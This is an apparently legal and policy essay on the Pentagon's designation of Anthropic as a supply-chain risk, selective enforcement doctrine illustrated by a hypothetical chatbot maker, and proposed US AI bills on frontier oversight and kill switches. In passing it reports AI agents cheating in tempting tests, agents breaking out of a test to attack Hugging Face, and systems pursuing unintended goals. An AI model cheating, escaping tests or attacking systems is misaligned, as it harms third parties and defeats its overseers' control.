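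The majority pointed out that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. One known case occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Lin found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix that problem. The D.C. Circuit also gave weight to the dispute over the overseas operation, which it said had left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

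The two readings of the statutes are compatible, because Congress wrote "adversary" in one law and "any person" in the other. The courts' views of the department's motive are harder to reconcile. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's reasoning. The department had given Anthropic a large contract even though the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding. Negotiations continued after Amodei published a long essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons. The department acted only when Anthropic finally refused the clause, so the majority concluded that it acted because of the refusal.

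Lin instead relied on the fact that Anthropic had resisted the clause in private for months, and nobody mentioned a supply-chain risk until the argument reached the newspapers. The timing can't show whether Anthropic's final refusal or its public criticism prompted the designation, because Amodei's statement of February 26 was both. Michael's assessment suggests that both played a part. Even so, the bans on business with civilian agencies and on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic went well beyond what the department needed to protect its own systems.

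### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the 2018 Act and didn't decide the free-speech question. She thought Congress had aimed the law at "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She warned that under the majority's reading, any contractor becomes a risk if it is willing and able to enforce limits the department considers unreasonable.

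Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, such as help with making biological weapons. If refusing a task counts as denying a function, whatever the motive, all of these developers fit the definition, and the department chooses which refusals to object to. The majority could answer that the department excluded Anthropic over a term it considered essential, not over just any refusal, but the department also decides which terms are essential.

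On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. The court had not announced a decision by November 20. That day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

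Until then, the designation under the 2018 Act stands. Contractors can't use Claude on defence contracts, as MeriTalk explained in April after the same court refused to pause the designation. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with most other agencies. The company had estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue.

### A risk test with no limit

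The test under the 2018 Act is whether there is a "risk" that someone may manipulate a product, but the Act sets no minimum level of risk. Read literally, the test covers even the safest supplier, just as even the AI agent that cheats least breaks a ban on all cheating.

The government can reasonably reply that nobody can measure the chance that a supplier will withhold or sabotage its model in a crisis. Nobody can rerun a war to count how often a supplier fails the army, as Gray Swan can count how often an AI agent cheats in a test. A number in the statute would make a guess look precise, and people could die while the government waited for better evidence.

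Without a limit, the main checks on an exclusion must be the requirements that it be necessary and that no less intrusive measure be available. In the California case, the government repeated the statutory phrase about less intrusive measures but did not discuss any. The obvious one was to stop buying Claude. The government argued that this wouldn't keep Claude out of subcontractors' work. Lin answered that Michael's assessment had not mentioned this problem and that ordinary procurement rules can also reach subcontractors.

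The department could instead require every supplier to deliver a fixed copy of its model, keep no remote access to it, and let the department test each replacement before installing it. Claude Gov already met all three conditions. The department could still refuse to buy from a company that rejected the "all lawful uses" contract term, without having to call the company a security threat.

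## Court challenges, disclosure and other limits on selective enforcement

Anthropic's case was unusual because a Pentagon official had expressed in writing his annoyance at the company's press statements. Most companies that an enforcer singles out will have no such document. Suppose a company called Corvid makes one of the five leading chatbots in the United States, and a regulation forbids any bypass of a chatbot's safeguards. In a public test, attackers get past Corvid's safeguards in 3% of attempts and past its rivals' in 2%, 4%, 6% and 9%. Three weeks after Corvid's founder publishes an attack on the government's AI policy, the regulator fines Corvid $50 million and takes no action against the other four.

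Corvid can't deny the violation, and arguing that nobody could have complied won't help it much. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court said that the criminal part of American food law does not demand what is "objectively impossible", but Corvid faces a civil fine under a different law and could have complied by switching its chatbot off. Its better argument is that the regulator treated it unequally.

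### Unequal treatment in American law

The classic case is *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886). San Francisco required laundries in wooden buildings to get permission from its board of supervisors. The board refused about 200 Chinese applicants, but let about 80 non-Chinese people keep operating and refused only one. The Supreme Court ordered the release of Yick Wo, a jailed laundry owner, because officials had applied a fair-looking law with "an evil eye and an unequal hand".

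Later challengers rarely had such lopsided numbers. In *Wayte v. United States* (1985), about 674,000 young men had failed to register for the draft, and the government was prosecuting only those who reported themselves or whom others reported. David Wayte had written to officials to announce his refusal. The Court required him to prove that the policy fell more heavily on protesters and that the government had chosen it *because of* that effect, not merely in spite of it. Wayte lost because the government had pursued the men who were easiest to find.

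*United States v. Armstrong* (1996) made it harder to get evidence of motive. Black defendants in a crack cocaine case asked for the prosecutors' files, pointing out that all 24 such cases their lawyers' office had closed in the previous year involved Black defendants. The Supreme Court refused because they had not shown that prosecutors had passed over similar offenders of other races. A defendant therefore needs some evidence of unequal treatment before a judge will order the government to hand over more.

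Corvid already has part of this evidence, because the public test shows that all four rivals break the same rule. The regulator will answer that the rivals aren't comparable. It might say that Corvid has more users, or that Corvid's model is better at hacking, so each bypass does more harm.

The small number of companies also makes selective enforcement hard to prove, whereas Yick Wo could rely on hundreds of decisions. A regulator choosing one of the five companies at random would pick Corvid, the critic, one time in five, so a single fine proves little. Three fines in a row on Corvid would happen by chance only once in 125 times, but Corvid would have to suffer all three before it could point to the pattern.

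A company can also claim to be a "class of one", without belonging to a persecuted group. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), a village demanded a 33-foot strip of land from Grace Olech before connecting her home to the water supply, although it had asked her neighbours for 15 feet. The Supreme Court let her sue. A class-of-one claimant must show that officials intentionally treated them differently from others in a similar position without a rational basis.

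But in 2008 the Court explained in *Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture* that this theory fits badly where officials must make individual choices. Its example was a police officer on a busy road where everybody speeds. The driver who gets the ticket can't complain merely that the officer had no particular reason to pick that car. Companies under a rule that none can fully meet are in the same position as those drivers, so a judge might reject Corvid's complaint for the same reason.

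The Court had already said something similar about businesses. In *Moog Industries v. Federal Trade Commission* (1958), a car parts company asked to delay an order against its illegal pricing until the agency had dealt with competitors who did the same. The Court ruled that whether to delay the order was the agency's decision, which courts should not overturn unless the agency had plainly abused its discretion.

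Corvid usually can't force the regulator to pursue its rivals either. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners asked the FDA to act against the use of unapproved drugs for executions. The FDA declined, and the Court held that judges should presume they can't review an agency's decision not to enforce. That presumption no longer holds if the statute specifies when the agency must act, or if the agency adopts a policy so extreme that it abandons its duties. The Delaney Clause does specify when the FDA must act, which helps explain why consumer groups could take the agency to court over cosmetic dyes.

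### When the target is a critic

Corvid's founder attacked government policy in an article, so the company can also claim retaliation for protected speech. It must generally show that the article was a substantial reason for the fine. The regulator can then defeat the claim by proving that it would have imposed the same fine anyway.

The Supreme Court has set a harder test for arrests. In *Nieves v. Bartlett* (2019), it held that a person whom police had good legal grounds to arrest usually can't sue for retaliation. If courts applied that to companies without exception, no company subject to an unmeetable rule could win a retaliation claim, because the regulator would always have good legal grounds to act. But the Court made an exception for people who have objective evidence that police don't usually arrest others for the same thing. Its example was someone who complains loudly about the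 police and is then arrested for jaywalking at a crossing where jaywalking is common.

*Gonzalez v. Trevino* (2024) made the exception easier to use. Sylvia Gonzalez, a city councillor in Texas who had campaigned against the city manager, was accused of hiding a government document after a petition turned up in her binder. Her lawyers searched ten years of local records and found no similar charge against anyone. A lower court had required her to identify a specific person who had done the same thing and gone free. The Supreme Court ruled that this requirement was too strict and that the records could count as evidence.

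Both cases concern arrests, and courts have not settled how far they apply to civil fines. Under either test, Corvid's best evidence would be that the regulator had never fined anyone for a bypass rate as low as 3% and had passed over a rival with a 9% rate. Corvid's case would be much weaker if the regulator had started with that rival and was working down to companies with lower rates.

Officials can also use selective enforcement without imposing a fine, by offering leniency. The Supreme Court case *NRA v. Vullo*, which also bears on Missouri's letters to chatbot makers, involved an alleged offer of this kind. New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had found illegal insurance policies endorsed by the National Rifle Association, and other groups had similar policies. According to the complaint, she told the insurer Lloyd's that she was less interested in those other violations so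 long as it stopped insuring gun groups.

The Court held that the illegality of the policies didn't excuse such an offer. The test is whether someone could reasonably understand an official's conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. So if the regulator hinted that it would drop Corvid's fine once the company's founder stopped writing articles, Corvid could sue even though it had broken the rule. But in 2025 an appeals court ruled that Vullo was personally immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

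The vagueness doctrine lets a court refuse to apply a law that gives no fair notice of what it forbids or that invites arbitrary enforcement. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Supreme Court threw out findings of indecency against two television networks over brief swearing and nudity, because the regulator had adopted its stricter policy only after the broadcasts. But courts tolerate more vagueness in business rules than in criminal ones, partly because companies can ask the regulator what a rule means. The doctrine also doesn't help against a rule that is clear but impossible to meet. Corvid could use it against a duty to be "responsible", or against the Energy Department's demand that chatbots not disadvantage any "viewpoint", but not against "no bypass", because Corvid knows exactly what that means.

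### No equality in illegality

European courts start from the principle that a person who has broken the law can't demand to escape punishment because someone else escaped it, which sounds worse for Corvid. German lawyers call this "no equality in injustice". The EU's Court of Justice applied it in a 2011 tax case brought by the gambling company Rank, holding that equal treatment doesn't entitle anyone to rely on an unlawful act that favoured somebody else. The principle is sensible, because an official who wrongly lets one polluter off shouldn't thereby give all the others a right to pollute.

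The principle works less well when nobody can comply. It assumes that everybody should obey the rule, and that the official who spared the rivals made a mistake that should be corrected. If no company can meet the rule, officials can keep the industry open only by sparing most of them.

European law also requires penalties to be proportionate, so Corvid could argue that $50 million is too much for a 3% bypass rate even if some fine is lawful. An authority must also follow its own consistent practice unless it has good reason not to. German courts have applied this rule to illegal buildings. An authority that wants to demolish one house in a street full of unlawful houses needs a plan with reasons for starting there, though it may begin with a test case.

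Published guidelines have a similar effect. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a case about a cartel of pipe makers, the Court of Justice held that the European Commission can't depart from its own guidelines on fines in an individual case without giving reasons compatible with equal treatment. A company can also challenge a decision as a misuse of powers, but it needs objective evidence that the authority acted mainly for some purpose other than the one it stated, which is as hard to prove as an American official's motive.

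### Secret orders and national security

All these tests depend on comparing how companies were treated, and secrecy hides the information needed to do that. Suppose the regulator sends Corvid a confidential letter that states no standard, as the Commerce Department did to Anthropic in June 2026. Corvid can't tell whether its rivals got letters, whether they had quietly agreed to conditions or whether officials ever tested their models. Under *Armstrong*, Corvid must already have some of that information before a judge will help it get more.

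The choice of statute can also rule out the usual kind of court challenge. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export control decisions from the general law that lets judges overturn an agency's arbitrary acts. Corvid could still bring constitutional claims, including retaliation, but it would have to prove a motive. If officials cite national security, a judge may read the evidence in private without Corvid's lawyers ever seeing it. Judges are also reluctant to second-guess officials about foreign threats.

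Judges have reason to be reluctant to overrule officials on security, since they have no staff to assess a hacking threat. Some secrecy is also justified, but officials can withhold how someone bypassed an AI system's safeguards and still disclose that the company must fix the flaw, how they will check the repair and whether they tested competitors in the same way.

*AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) criticised Trump's June executive order on AI for relying on broad executive discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking. The framework that followed was still unpublished in October, which gives a company even less to compare itself with.

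*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) proposes borrowing protections from free speech law for any system that licenses model weights, whether or not weights count as speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), for example, the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly and, if they wanted to ban a film, to go to court and prove that the ban was justified. Under a similar rule for AI, the government would have to justify its order first, so Corvid would not have to prove anyone's motive.

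### Published reasons and time to cure

Administrative safeguards can help limit selective enforcement before anyone sues. If the regulator publishes its priorities, such as "highest bypass rates first", Corvid can show that the regulator should have acted against the 9% company first. If the regulator must give written reasons, it can't tell Corvid the problem is its bypass rate and later tell a judge it was the number of users.

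Notice and time to fix a violation protect a company from losing its business over a fault it could have repaired in a week. They help much less if the notice only repeats a rule that no system can meet. No amount of time would let Corvid build safeguards that nobody can get past, so the notice has to identify a particular bypass and specify what repair would be enough. Appeals also have to be fast, because a company can lose its customers to rivals long before a court rules.

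### California's duty to follow one's own plan

Legislators can also avoid the problem by writing a duty that companies can meet. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies mainly to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and then follow it. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation.

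Under this law a jailbreak isn't a violation in itself. If Corvid promises in its framework that outside experts will test each model before release, the attorney general has to show that Corvid skipped the test, so Corvid can protect itself by doing what it promised.

The weakness is that companies write their own promises. Suppose Corvid commits to 500 hours of outside testing and does 450, while a rival commits to "appropriate" testing and does 50. Corvid has broken its framework and the rival probably hasn't, though Corvid tested nine times as much. The law requires companies to cover certain subjects and penalises false statements about the risks, but a cautious lawyer will still advise them to promise little.

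### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would adopt much of California's approach and limit the government's power to shut a model down. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on July 23, with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, as a leading co-sponsor. Obernolte presents it as a national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53 and laws from New York and Illinois as the state laws the bill is meant to displace.

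Large developers would have to publish a framework and comply with it, as in California, but the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements, which would make it harder for developers to promise almost nothing. An independent auditor would check each year whether the company had "substantially complied", and the company couldn't tie the auditor's pay to the result.

The biggest developers would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether each model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest experts could easily disagree on this judgement. The bill reduces the problem by not fining a company simply for a bad assessment, though it does fine companies for refusing access or failing to respond to the verifier. Verifiers have reason to be strict because they can lose their licences if a model they approved turns out to fall short.

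State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports and bring their own cases. More officials could then single out a company like Corvid, but no one official could promise a favoured rival that it was safe from enforcement.

Under the bill, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The bill would also give companies guarantees that Anthropic did not have in June. Every order would have to describe the danger, the conditions for lifting the order and, if the company could fix the fault, how to do so. The secretary would have to lift the order once the company met the conditions, and would have 14 days to answer any request to lift it.

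The protections have gaps, though. A provisional order can last 45 days, and the company can't bring an ordinary court challenge until a final order replaces it. The company can get a hearing within the department, where the secretary must show adequate evidence, but the secretary also chooses the hearing officer. The order against Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so an identical one could end without a judge ever reviewing its evidence. The secretary must publish final orders, with redactions, but only Congress automatically gets a copy of a provisional order, so the public might not see it.

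The bill also requires the secretary to apply any published methods for assessing the danger before issuing a final order, but it doesn't require the secretary to publish any. An official who wants discretion therefore has a reason not to publish them. Nothing in the bill requires the secretary to treat equally dangerous models alike.

Its most important limit is a clause that makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could no longer use a confidential export letter for that purpose. But the clause covers only restrictions made for that reason, so officials could argue that it didn't apply if they said they were worried about foreign access or an unreliable military supplier.

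### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a narrower bill on the same day. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies with at least $500 million in revenue from a powerful AI system to be able to cut off users and shut the system down. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes Moran as calling for "achievable policy". Companies can meet this requirement for models on their own servers, as Anthropic showed when it took Fable offline in an evening. They cannot switch off copies that people have already downloaded, so the requirement would be impossible to meet for open models if officials applied it to those copies. The bill requires officials to consider how companies release model weights when defining which systems it covers.

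The bill would also let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown or a milder step after an incident:

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Warning before an order | Notice and a chance to fix the fault, unless the danger is too urgent | None required |
| Conditions for lifting it | The order must state them | None required |
| Expiry | 45 days if provisional, 90 days if final (renewable) | None |
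| Review by the department | Decision within 30 days of a request for a hearing | Request within 48 hours; silence for five days counts as refusal |
| Review by a court | After a final order | On a petition within 60 days |
| Maximum penalty for disobeying | $10 million a day | $20 million a day |

The incidents that allow an order include ten deaths or $100 million in damage. They also include any case, outside testing, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. This has no minimum severity. Gray Swan's best model cheated in 0.8% of runs designed to tempt it. Suppose that an AI agent misbehaves a thousand times less often in ordinary work, and that a company's agents do ten million tasks a day:

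10,000,000 × 0.8% ÷ 1,000 = 80 incidents a day

Read literally, the bill would require the company to report all 80 incidents, and each could justify an order. The main protection is that an order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, so a court should reject a shutdown over a deleted file. Companies also get 30 days to correct trivial violations, and officials must consider good-faith efforts when setting a fine.

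The sponsors have a strong reason for wanting the power. OpenAI's agents had just broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, and Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) presents the bill as a defence against catastrophic harm. His *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), published in August, cites further hacks by AI agents. A government that had to hold a hearing first might act too late.

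Neither bill seems close to passing. LegiScan's tracking page, *US HB9925* (2026), showed no action on the FRONTIER Act by early September beyond its referral to two committees. Eleven AI bills had cleared committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress and a president opposed to regulation. The Senate blocked a separate proposal, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, that same week, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

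Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the next Congress to want tougher rules but points out that they would have to survive a presidential veto.

### The case for leaving officials a choice

Every limit described above takes time and staff from a regulator that may have little of either. If an agency can investigate 20 cases a year and learns of 1,000 violations, it has to ignore 98% of them. In *Heckler*, the Supreme Court reasoned that an agency knows better than a judge which cases it can win, which matter most and whether it has the resources to pursue them. If every ignored violation gave somebody grounds to sue, the agency would spend its budget defending its choices.

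Suing one company can also be the fairest way to settle what an unclear rule means. A regulator that takes a single large company to court gets a ruling that clarifies the rule for the rest of the industry, at a fraction of the cost of suing everyone. The chosen company bears the expense, so the regulator ought to ask for a modest penalty or none.

New hazards are harder to plan for. A list of priorities written in 2023 would probably have put false statements and offensive text near the top, and is unlikely to have included anything like the attack on Hugging Face. A regulator bound to that list would have had to deal with offensive text before turning to the attack.

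Companies can also exploit fixed criteria. If the regulator announces that it will act only on bypass rates above 5%, Corvid's rival with a 6% rate has good reason to get down to 4.9% and stop there. The rival with a 2% rate learns that it could weaken its safeguards and still avoid enforcement. If the regulator bases its decisions on the number of complaints, a company can organise complaints against a competitor.

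Independent review can partly check selective enforcement when an agency has to keep its selection criteria secret. The US Internal Revenue Service doesn't disclose its formula for choosing which tax returns to audit, since taxpayers could adjust their returns to avoid an audit, but a separate inspector general can examine how it chooses. In 2013 the inspector general found that officials had picked out applications for tax-exempt status for extra scrutiny by looking for names such as "Tea Party", a conservative movement. A later review found that they had also used left-leaning terms.

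An AI regulator could give its enforcement criteria to an inspector before it opens any cases. Companies wouldn't see the criteria, so they couldn't aim for the threshold, and the inspector could check afterwards whether the regulator had followed them when it fined a company such as Corvid. This would work only if the inspector were independent, which is hard to guarantee. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in one night.
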